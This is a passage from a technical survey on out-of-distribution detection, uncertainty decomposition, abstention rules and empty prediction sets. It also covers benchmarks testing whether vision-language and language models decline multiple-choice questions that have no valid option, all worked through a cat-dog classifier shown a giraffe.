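Li and colleagues found that applying outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 network improved detection of most unseen classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points on inputs with covariate shift, such as noisy pictures and pictures of the same classes from other sources. A network that has learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures may also be uncertain about a cartoon dog, even if its owner would prefer the answer "dog".

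They also tried adding a class for foreign inputs. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They used only two kinds of outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used millions of varied pictures. The experiment shows that coverage matters, but not how much is enough.

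Larger models identified outside inputs better, but still imperfectly. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of the highest class probability fell from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for DINOv2's ViT-G/14, the largest model compared, which learned its features from internet images. The oracle's AUROC on that model's features was still below 0.95.

Some gains from scale come from pretraining on data that includes the "foreign" classes. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-OOD's pictures, became much better at detecting those pictures, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. An engineer may not mind this overlap, because a pet classifier built on a network trained on giraffes is more likely to have features that separate them from dogs, even if "giraffe" isn't one of its final labels.

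### When more data removes epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues' argument that unlimited data removes epistemic uncertainty holds only if the data single out one model. Their experiment almost guarantees this, because they trained only a linear layer on the fixed features of an ImageNet network. The layer classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and they computed a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over its weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection of outside inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network.

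How fast the uncertainty vanishes depends on whether the training pictures contain any trace of the new feature. Suppose the layer has a weight for neck length, with a prior standard deviation of 1. If we treat the other weights as known, a training picture with neck score s adds about p(1 − p)s² to the inverse of that weight's variance, where p is the probability of "dog". If p = 0.9 throughout and the giraffe has a neck score of 1, the weight adds the following standard deviation to the giraffe's logit.

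| Training pictures | Pets score exactly 0 for neck length | Pets score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

If pets never activate the feature, training on more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, as in Young's two-region example. If pets activate it slightly, training on a million of them removes nearly all the uncertainty, but only because the model assumes that an effect measured at 0.1 continues in a straight line to 1. A more flexible model would remain uncertain about the giraffe.

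The claim therefore doesn't hold for every family of models. The narrower point still holds, because epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement about the label, and the remaining hypotheses may agree on how to label a giraffe.

### The ceiling on an ensemble's disagreement

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, add a limit that holds for any input. For an ensemble of M equally weighted networks, the mutual information between the label and the choice of network can't exceed log M. If someone picks one of five networks at random, identifying it takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and learning a label can't provide more than that. The mutual information also can't exceed log K, where K is the number of labels. For a cat-dog classifier this is one bit. Two networks already reach it if one is certain that a giraffe is a cat and the other is certain that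 it's a dog, so the measured disagreement can't be any higher with a hundred networks.

A ceiling on the score doesn't by itself prevent detection. If every pet scored below 0.1 bits and every giraffe above 0.9, the AUROC would be 1. But the ceiling does keep the score from rising indefinitely as inputs get stranger. In practice, detection depends on whether familiar pictures reach the same high values.

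Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 pictures, and the house numbers' epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher. When they discarded the most uncertain pictures first and measured accuracy on the rest, epistemic uncertainty gave the worst ordering, while aleatoric uncertainty and the highest class probability both did better.

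The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so they were bound to be uncertain about many familiar pictures. Better networks might separate the groups more clearly. Another of their tests better supports the usual division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When they swapped the labels of up to half of the cats and dogs in training, average aleatoric uncertainty rose while epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as the textbook account predicts.

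They propose treating the plausibility of the input, p(x), as a third kind of uncertainty, which they call domain uncertainty. The classifier's output then becomes one factor of a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

A picture of a giraffe that the classifier labels 99% dog would get a low joint value because giraffes are rare or absent in training. Aldomà and colleagues concede that estimating p(x) for pictures is very difficult, and that the product hides which factor is low. For example, a common picture with a 50% chance of being a dog gets the same value as a picture half as common that is certainly a dog. Keeping the two numbers separate shows which one is low.

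### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) would not give the probability that an input is foreign, because by Bayes' theorem that also depends on how often foreign sources produce the input. Li and colleagues illustrate this using a single number x instead of a picture. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The results below assume that both sources are equally common.

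| x | Density of familiar inputs | Probability that x is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.2% |
| −1 | 0.242 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 88% |

A better model of the training data can be a worse detector of foreign inputs. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably foreign. A detector that flags low density treats them alike, and its AUROC is 0.855. If the detector instead uses a normal density with a different centre, its AUROC rises towards 0.921, the best possible, as that centre moves towards minus infinity, even though the density fits the familiar inputs worse and worse.

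Li and colleagues found the same conflict in practice. They modelled the features of ImageNet pictures with one Gaussian per class, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the estimated covariance, step by step, with a generic one. Each step improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

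Density also depends on details that shouldn't matter. If a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs but 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds, a model that tracks breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so an ordinary dog looks more foreign than an ordinary cat. Changing how a quantity is recorded can have a similar effect. Suppose brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. If its square is recorded instead, the density becomes 5 for a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 for a brightness of 0.9, although the pictures haven't changed.

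The likelihood ratio p(x|out)/p(x|in) avoids the problem with units because a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* argues that this ratio is the principled test for foreign inputs, rather than a fix for density-based tests. But the ratio requires a specified distribution for foreign inputs. If their mean were −2 instead of 2, the order of the values in the last column of the table would reverse. A plain density threshold also assumes an outside distribution, since it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio with a uniform one.

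### What a detector could learn from familiar data alone

Learning theory also points to the need to describe the outside. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable for a family of distributions if some algorithm that trains only on familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best available detector as the data grow, for any inside and outside distributions in the family. They prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all distributions.

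When familiar and foreign inputs look alike, the right rule for rejecting them depends on how common foreign inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. Suppose all foreign pictures and 10% of familiar ones are unrecognisable blurs. If 1% of incoming pictures are foreign, accepting blurs causes errors on 1% of pictures and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If half are foreign, accepting blurs causes errors on 50% and rejecting them causes errors on 5%.

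Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when the inside and outside distributions don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that detection is still not always learnable when the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another. Infinitely many boundaries between inside and outside fit any finite set of pet photographs, and some of them put the next labrador outside and the giraffe inside.

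For neural networks, one of the conditions Fang and colleagues find is that the number of possible inputs must be finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but that gives little reassurance in practice. The number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per value, has more than 360,000 digits.

A gap between familiar and foreign inputs is more useful. If every foreign input is farther than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example, and accepts all of those, will never accept a foreign input. With enough data, it will accept nearly every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results without a gap if the density on one side can't change too abruptly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have properties like these.

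Whether a gap exists depends on how one measures distance. Raw pixels are a poor choice because two photographs of the same cat can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a cat and a giraffe against the same background. Engineers therefore measure distance between features. In the airplane, cat and truck experiment, the dogs' features overlapped closely with the cats'. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable when foreign pictures differ clearly in both content and style, and leave the case of similar pictures open. A giraffe photographed in the same gardens as the pets could belong to either case.

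### Catching foreign inputs and catching mistakes

Guérin and colleagues would judge a safety monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions. They find that good results at detecting OOD inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by those results doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. *ImageNet-OOD* describes the two aims as new-class detection and failure detection.

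Suppose 1,000 pictures arrive at the pet classifier.

| Pictures | Number | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of familiar kinds of pet | 900 | 40 |
| Cartoon cats and dogs | 60 | 10 |
| Giraffes | 40 | 40 |

A perfect detector of inputs from outside the training distribution rejects the 60 cartoons and 40 giraffes, so it discards 50 correct predictions about cartoons and accepts 40 wrong predictions about ordinary pets. A perfect error monitor rejects only the 90 wrong predictions.

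Suppose a monitor is judged by whether it flags the classifier's errors. Every giraffe shown to a classifier with no giraffe label still counts as an error, but the monitor also gets credit for accepting lucky guesses. A network that picks at random between two labels for unfamiliar cartoons will get about half of them right, and few engineers would want it to act on those answers.

The distinction also affects how much the overlap between uncertain pets and giraffes matters. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) finds that existing detectors are poor at separating misclassified familiar pictures from foreign ones. That is a serious fault for finding pictures of new animals, but it matters much less for a monitor that only has to withhold doubtful answers, since it should withhold answers for both groups.

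Some defenders of detectors accept that detecting unseen classes is the wrong goal. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* proposes using them to catch subtle covariate shifts that leave the correct answer unchanged but make the network less accurate. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, adding such a detector cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. This figure comes from a cost-benefit analysis rather than a clinical trial, but it does measure the detector's practical value to its users.

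Different causes of uncertainty also call for different responses. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) separate out the uncertainty that a clearer input would remove, as when someone asks "Who won the race?" without saying which race. In their experiments, this component was the best of three at finding incomplete inputs, while the aleatoric uncertainty left after clarification was the best at finding errors on familiar data. Asking for another photograph may help when the picture of a pet is blurred, but a sharper photograph of the giraffe would still leave the classifier with two false labels.

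## Abstaining, answering "none of these" and returning an empty set

A pet classifier shown a photograph of a giraffe can give outputs other than probabilities for "cat" and "dog", and each means something different about the picture. Its designer can let it abstain, which means declining to give a label, or add the label "none of these". The designer can also have it return a prediction set, which lists every label it can't rule out and may be empty.

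| Reply | Claim about the picture | For a giraffe | For a cartoon dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | None | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| "None of these" | It shows neither a cat nor a dog | True | False |
| Empty prediction set | It is unlike most training cats and most training dogs | True | Probably true |

*Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty set as a form of abstention when describing how its algorithm handles outliers. A program may well respond to an empty set and an abstention in the same way, but only the empty set can be wrong about the picture, because it rules out every label.

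### When abstaining costs less than answering

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1. If the most probable label has probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. This is at most 0.1 when p is at least 0.9, so the classifier should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If abstaining has a loss of c, the threshold is 1 − c.

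The classifier abstains on the spaniel it scored as 88% dog, because the expected loss from answering is 0.12, slightly more than the loss from abstaining. If it scores a giraffe as 99% dog, the expected loss under the rule is only 0.01, so it answers "dog", but the actual loss is 1 because the answer is wrong.

The derivation assumes that 1 − p is the chance of an error, which holds if p is the true conditional probability and one of the labels is correct. For the giraffe, the chance of an error is 1 whichever label the classifier returns. A stricter threshold of 0.995 would catch this giraffe but would also make the classifier abstain on every pet that gets between 90% and 99.5%. If training with outlier exposure has succeeded and the giraffe gets 50% dog, Chow's rule abstains at any threshold above 0.5, but the rule itself adds no information about whether a picture is foreign.

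### Adding the chance that the picture is foreign

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend Chow's rule to a stream that contains both familiar and foreign pictures. Let c_in be the cost of abstaining on a familiar picture and c_out the cost of answering a foreign one. A wrong label on a familiar picture costs 1 − c_in − c_out, so that the three costs sum to one. For a picture x, answering then contributes

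(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − p_max) + c_out · p_out(x)

to the total expected cost, where p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of familiar and foreign pictures and p_max is the top class probability among familiar pictures. Abstaining contributes c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule, which is to abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p_max) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

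If c_out is zero, the optimal rule is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to one, the decision depends only on the likelihood ratio and not on the class probabilities. When p_in(x) is zero, the best decision is always to abstain.

Setting c_in = 0.08 and c_out = 0.12 leaves 0.8 for a wrong label. Without foreign pictures, the threshold would be 90% as before.

| Picture | Top probability | p_out/p_in | Left side of the rule | Decision |
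|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear spaniel | 99% | 0.01 | 0.009 | Answer |
| Blurred pet | 60% | 0.01 | 0.321 | Abstain |
| Slightly odd photograph of a dog | 92% | 0.2 | 0.088 | Abstain |
| Giraffe | 99% | 100 | 12.008 | Abstain |

Neither Chow's rule nor the ratio alone would justify rejecting the odd photograph, but the two small doubts add up to more than 0.08. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies a confidence score by a foreignness score. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC can be suboptimal because the best rule adds such terms. They also show that thresholding the top probability alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the foreign pictures simply belong to unseen classes.

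The difficulty now is that nobody knows p_out(x)/p_in(x) for real pictures. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest substituting the score of an existing detector or, if a deployed system has collected an unlabelled mixture of familiar and foreign pictures, training a network to estimate the ratio. They prove that the extra loss is bounded by the errors in the estimated class probabilities and ratio. If the estimated ratio for the giraffe is 0.01, the rule treats the giraffe like the spaniel and answers "dog". Setting c_in and c_out also requires forecasting the share of familiar pictures in the stream, because both depend on that share as well as on how harmful each mistake is.

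### Conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor's proposal for "conservative classifiers" is based on what tests can show about a classifier's average performance, not on its confidence. Suppose using the classifier's answer on a picture x incurs an unknown loss c(x), and tests show that the average loss on training pictures is at most 1. Abstaining, for instance by asking a person, always incurs a loss of k.

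A classifier can have a low average loss on its training pictures and still have a very high loss on rare ones. If one training picture in a million is a giraffe, each mistake about a giraffe could carry a loss of 1,000,000 without raising the average above 1. If giraffes make up 1% of the pictures in use, always trusting the classifier could then lead to an average loss of 10,000 per picture.

The proposal guards against the worst cost function that fits the test results. Let p_use(x) be the system's forecast of how common x will be in use, and let π(x) be the chance that it uses the classifier's answer on x. An opponent who chooses the costs would put them all where π(x) · p_use(x)/p_train(x) is greatest. Capping this quantity at some number d therefore caps the expected loss from using the classifier at d, and the least restrictive way to do so is

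π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x)/p_use(x)}

The designer then chooses d to minimise the sum of d and k times the overall chance of abstaining. With k = 10 and the giraffes above, the best d is about 0.99. The system accepts the classifier's answer on every pet and on about one giraffe in 10,000. The worst-case loss is about 1.09 per picture, compared with 10 for always abstaining and 10,000 for never abstaining.

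Unlike a detector, the rule doesn't reject inputs just for being rare. If giraffes are as rare in use as they were in training, the system accepts the classifier's answer on all of them, because the tests already limit how much giraffes can add to the average loss. This protects an owner who cares about the average, but the classifier is still wrong whenever it labels a giraffe "dog".

The argument assumes that the designer knows the training distribution and can accurately forecast the pictures the system will receive in use. It also assumes that losses add up across pictures and, when there are many pictures, that the system's decisions don't affect which ones arrive later. An irrelevant detail can defeat the argument. If every picture carries a timestamp, all pictures in use have later timestamps than the training pictures, so the system abstains on nearly everything. Randomly accepting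 one giraffe in 10,000 is also odd, since it makes sense only as a defence against an imaginary opponent.

### What "none of these" means

Adding a third label, "none of these", removes the false assumption that every input is a cat or a dog. The correct probabilities for a giraffe are then 0% cat, 0% dog and 100% "none of these", which sum to one as softmax requires. De Finetti treated a conditional claim as a bet that is refunded if its condition is false, so on his reading "a dog, given that it is a cat or a dog" has no truth value for a giraffe. A bet on "none of these" has no such condition, and it pays out for a giraffe.

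The designer of a cat-and-dog classifier has to decide whether "none of these" means "neither a cat nor a dog" or "unlike anything in the training set". A cartoon dog is still a dog, but it may be unlike anything in the training set. A network trained with cartoons in its "none of these" class has learned something closer to the second meaning, so it may reject a drawing of a poodle that its owner expected it to label "dog".

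The probability of "none" depends on which foreign pictures the designer expects. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe the pictures in use as a mixture of the known classes and one outlier class. As in Meinke and Hein's mixture, the probability of "none" is then ε · e(x)/f_use(x), where ε is the share of outliers, e(x) is their density and f_use(x) is the density of all pictures in use.

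Suppose the camera captures only a patch of tan hide. Such a patch is five times as common in giraffe photographs as in pet photographs, and house numbers never look like it.

| Share of foreign pictures | All are giraffes | Half are giraffes, half house numbers | All are house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 22% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 71% | 0% |

The cells contain the correct probability of "none" for the same patch under different forecasts, and we can't tell from the training pictures which forecast is right. If the camera captures the whole giraffe and no pet looks like that, the probability is 100% under every forecast that includes giraffes at all. Under a forecast that leaves them out, the calculation again gives 0/0.

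Guan and Tibshirani estimate ε, the share of outliers among the pictures a classifier receives in use, by looking for regions where they assume no outlier falls. Suppose that 20% of dogs and 20% of cats are unmistakable, meaning that nothing else looks like them. If unmistakable dogs make up 10% of the pictures and unmistakable cats 8%, then dogs make up 50% of the pictures and cats 40%, so the remaining 10% must be outliers. The estimate goes wrong if the pictures include wolves that look like unmistakable dogs.

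In practice, a network learns the extra class from examples and can do poorly on inputs unlike them. Li and colleagues' network, which learned the class from cups and skyscrapers, did poorly on hamsters. *Open-Category Classification*, a forum post that cites Taylor's proposal, suggests replacing the examples with a penalty in the training loss. The penalty is for the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to known classes, so most inputs should get the label "unknown". This share is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which splits inputs by simple thresholds, but not for a neural network on images, so the post proposes measuring it in a compressed representation of the images.

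The post reports no experiments, and the penalty may reward the wrong behavior. Almost all possible pixel arrays look like static, and natural photographs make up a negligible share, so a classifier could do well under the penalty by labeling all static "unknown" while still calling every giraffe a dog. Using a compressed representation would help only if giraffes take up a reasonable share of it and lie apart from dogs.

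### Sets that can be empty

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, build a classifier that treats each label separately. For every class y, it estimates p(x|y), which describes how common a picture like x is among pictures of that class. It then sets a threshold t_y that a share 1 − α of the class's own pictures exceed, and returns

C(x) = {y : p(x|y) ≥ t_y}

With α = 0.05, the answer includes "dog" unless the picture is less typical than about 95% of dog pictures. A clear photo of a spaniel should get {dog}, a blurred photo of a pet {cat, dog}, and a photo of a giraffe the empty set. The probabilities of the two labels don't have to sum to 1, so a giraffe can fail both tests.

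Thresholding p(y|x) instead gives nearly the opposite result. With a threshold of 60%, the blurred pet, whose probability is split 50/50 between two labels, gets the empty set even though both labels are plausible. The giraffe, classified as a dog with 99% probability, gets {dog}. Hechtlinger and colleagues use this contrast to argue for thresholding p(x|y).

They tested the method on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An existing network turned each picture into 2,048 features, and they estimated a separate density of these features for each class. At α = 0.01, all 100 pictures of random noise got the empty set. An ordinary classifier, Inception-v4, gave the noise an average probability of 8% for "kite" and 3% for "envelope". All 11 Jackson Pollock paintings they tried also got the empty set, while Inception-v4 assigned 7 of them to a class such as "spider web", "ant" or "poncho" with a probability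 above 50%.

The result for the paintings is weaker than it looks because it used α = 0.5, at which about 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures also got the empty set. ImageNet has no "boxing" class, yet a photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got the empty set only once α reached about 0.55. Inception-v4 scored it 38% "volleyball". Noise is evidently easy to reject, but rejecting natural photographs of unseen things may require a threshold that also rejects many photographs of familiar things.

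If each class has its own density, someone who collects enough giraffe photographs can add "giraffe" to the list of classes without retraining the rest of the classifier.

### What the coverage guarantee covers

Prediction sets of this kind are guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, a property called coverage. Hechtlinger and colleagues obtain this guarantee for any distribution and any number of examples by estimating the densities on one part of the data and setting the thresholds on another.

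This follows from a ranking argument. Suppose the designer sets aside 99 dog photographs and scores how typical each one is. If a new photograph shows a dog from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A rule that drops the label "dog" for the five least typical places therefore drops it for 5% of new dogs, even if the score measures typicality poorly.

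The argument doesn't apply to the giraffe, because a giraffe isn't a random draw from the source of the dog photographs and could take any place in the ranking. The guarantee also concerns the correct label, which no set can contain because it isn't on the list. Nor does coverage set a minimum on how often giraffes get the empty set. Suppose a score ranks pictures at random, separately for each label. Each label then stays in the set 95% of the time, so coverage is 95% for cats and dogs, but a giraffe gets the empty set only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Returning {cat, dog} for every picture would give 100% coverage and reject no giraffes.

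Covariate shift also breaks the guarantee, even though the correct label is one of the options. Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender in celebrity photographs. Its accuracy was 96% on the collection it was trained for, but 58% on another collection with more varied poses. Prediction sets based on the same features could contain the correct label for much more than 58% of the faces, but only by giving many faces both labels.

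Guan and Tibshirani keep the coverage guarantee and improve the rejection of outliers. They observe that a density estimated for one class ignores what separates it from the others. Their method, BCOPS, also uses unlabelled pictures from the stream the classifier will face. For each class, it trains a second classifier to tell that class's training pictures from the pictures in use, and so estimates

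v_y(x) = p(x|y) / [p(x|y) + f_use(x)]

A label y stays in the set only if v_y(x) is high enough compared with the values of v_y for known examples of class y. A picture of a giraffe gets the empty set if similar pictures are much more common in use than among the training pictures of either cats or dogs. Conservative classifiers rely on a similar comparison, but the system has to forecast which pictures will appear in use.

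In a simulation with ten features, two known classes differed only in the first feature and the outliers stood out only in the second. Coverage for the known classes was between 94% and 97% with every method.

| Method | Outliers that got the empty set | Known points that got exactly the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate density for each class | 46% | 57% |
| Comparison among known classes only | 20% | 94% |
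| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

Methods with almost the same coverage rejected from 20% to 84% of the outliers. When Guan and Tibshirani trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, BCOPS was also the best at handling the unseen digits, though it did slightly worse on the known digits than the method that compares known classes with one another. In a test on computer-network traffic, about 3.5% of the connections were attacks of kinds absent from training. Guan and Tibshirani estimated that 95% of these attacks got the empty set at an α of only 0.05%.

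BCOPS needs a batch of pictures from the stream, and foreign pictures must make up enough of the batch to affect the method. One giraffe among a million pets would hardly change f_use, so the second classifier would be unlikely to learn what a giraffe looks like.

### Models that take their labels from the prompt

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, and many can reply in free text. Shown the giraffe and asked what animal it is, a current model can answer "giraffe". It has no fixed list of labels, so anyone who wants one has to put it in the prompt.

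*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests such models with prompts that list all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with prompts that offer four options, one of which is always correct, and with prompts that let the model answer freely. A program then replaces each free answer with the most similar class name, so a correct "giraffe" would become "cat" or "dog" if those were the only classes. The prompts in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) instead let the model fall back on a broader label it is sure of, such as "animal", or reply "None".

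An open list also allows the labels themselves to be changed, which is the useful change for the giraffe. When Vashurin and colleagues calculate how much a clearer input would help, they assume that the possible labels stay the same.

### Whether models reject a list of wrong answers

A model that can name the giraffe in a photograph may still reply "dog" if the prompt offers only "cat" and "dog". *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test of this weakness, covering three situations. The correct answer may be missing from the options ("cat" or "dog"), the options may not fit the question at all ("Tuesday" or "Wednesday"), or the question may not fit the picture ("What colour is the car?"). Most models, including GPT-4V, struggled in the 2024 workshop version, *Unsolvable Problem Detection for Vision Language Models* (Miyai, 2024).

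When the correct answer is missing from the options, as with the giraffe, the classifier may need a different remedy. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) identified internal features of a vision-language model that were more active when it correctly declined to answer, and others that were more active when it answered correctly. Strengthening the first group and suppressing the second made the model better at rejecting mismatched questions and options. It helped less when only the correct answer was missing, where ordinary uncertainty scores remained competitive. That makes sense, because "cat" and "dog" are the right kind of answer to a question about an animal, and only the picture shows that they are wrong.

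Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a text-only version. They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, removed the correct option from each, and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Chose a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions it had solved every time |
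|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that not knowing the answer explains little of the models' failure. They had found the correct answer in every earlier run but still chose another option after it was removed.

Chow's reasoning suggests that the models may have chosen an option because guessing raised their expected score. With 4 points for a correct answer and a 1-point penalty for a wrong one, choosing an option raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 33% with a 2-point penalty and falls to 11% with a half-point penalty. If this were the reason, the models should have abstained more as the penalty grew. But GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices on questions it had always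 solved barely changed, at 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% for penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. The wording of the instruction mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate was 31.2% when the prompt only stated the penalties, and 9.1% when it also mentioned that no option might be valid.

The models may do better on mathematics than on other subjects because they can work out an answer and check whether it is listed. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% on the mathematics questions. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways, such as the number of options.

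Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, made missing answers harder to notice by pooling the options of five questions about the same text into one list and deleting two of the correct answers. The models were allowed to leave questions unanswered. Seven of the eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still answered between 87% and 100% of the questions that had lost their answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of them. When each question instead had its own short list that included "none of these", the rates fell to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models also declined more questions that did have an answer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, that error rose from 14% to 27%. The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

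Results with pictures and video are similar or worse. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from the options for questions about videos. When "none of the above" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time and GPT-4o 31.0%. Without that option or any hint, no model detected the problem in more than 2.4% of cases. Showing the models more frames from each video raised their accuracy on ordinary questions but made them less likely to detect a missing answer.

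Much of the failure to abstain seems to come from the list of options itself. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o abstained on 73.8% of unanswerable questions about objects and animals when it had a list of options, and on 93.0% when it had none. *TRAPSBench* (2026) compares questions that are impossible because of their wording, such as one about the weight of a colour, with questions that the video doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. Models were typically about four times as likely to detect the first kind. Asking whether a giraffe is a cat or a dog belongs with the second, harder kind, because the wording makes sense.

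It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions that lack necessary details, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions that a robot couldn't carry out as stated. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing and in 2.6% of cases where several objects fitted the description. GPT 5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more.

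Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they told models to check each option against the video. One model's rate of choosing "none of the above" rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. These results are compatible if models usually use extra reasoning to find an answer, and it helps them abstain only when they are prompted to check the options. The tests differ too much to settle the matter, since only some use lists of wrong options. Most of the models tested are also older or smaller than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

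### What counts as outside for such a model

Training collections gathered from the web contain many giraffes, so a giraffe photograph isn't outside the training distribution of a large vision-language model in any ordinary sense. When such a model answers "dog", the error comes from how it handles the question, and a detector of unusual pictures should not reject the photograph. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check less obvious cases.

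Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Remains OOD?* that a list of labels no longer describes what a model can recognise, and they propose a boundary for each model instead. A thing counts as OOD for a model if the model's similarity score between a picture of it and its name doesn't exceed a threshold. They set the threshold using 2,000 reference pictures of digits, pets and other common things, so that only about 5% of such pictures exceed it for any name on the benchmark's list.

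They applied this to 37 models and 30,752 pictures of 553 things, including fictional objects, recent inventions and familiar things from unusual viewpoints. The models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the pictures. Newer models weren't consistently better. Those released in 2024 averaged 74.6%, and those released in 2025 averaged 72.5%.

This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure distance from the training data. A model trained on thousands of giraffes may still give a low score to one photographed from directly above, which Luo and colleagues would class as OOD. The model may also give a high score to a blue giraffe, which it never encountered, because it learned "blue" and "giraffe" separately. Luo and colleagues would class that image as recognised.

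The label-based convention gives no stable answer either, because the labels can change with the prompt. The giraffe photograph is then OOD when the prompt is "Is this a cat or a dog?" and in-distribution when the prompt is "Which animal is this?", although the picture, the model and its training data are the same.
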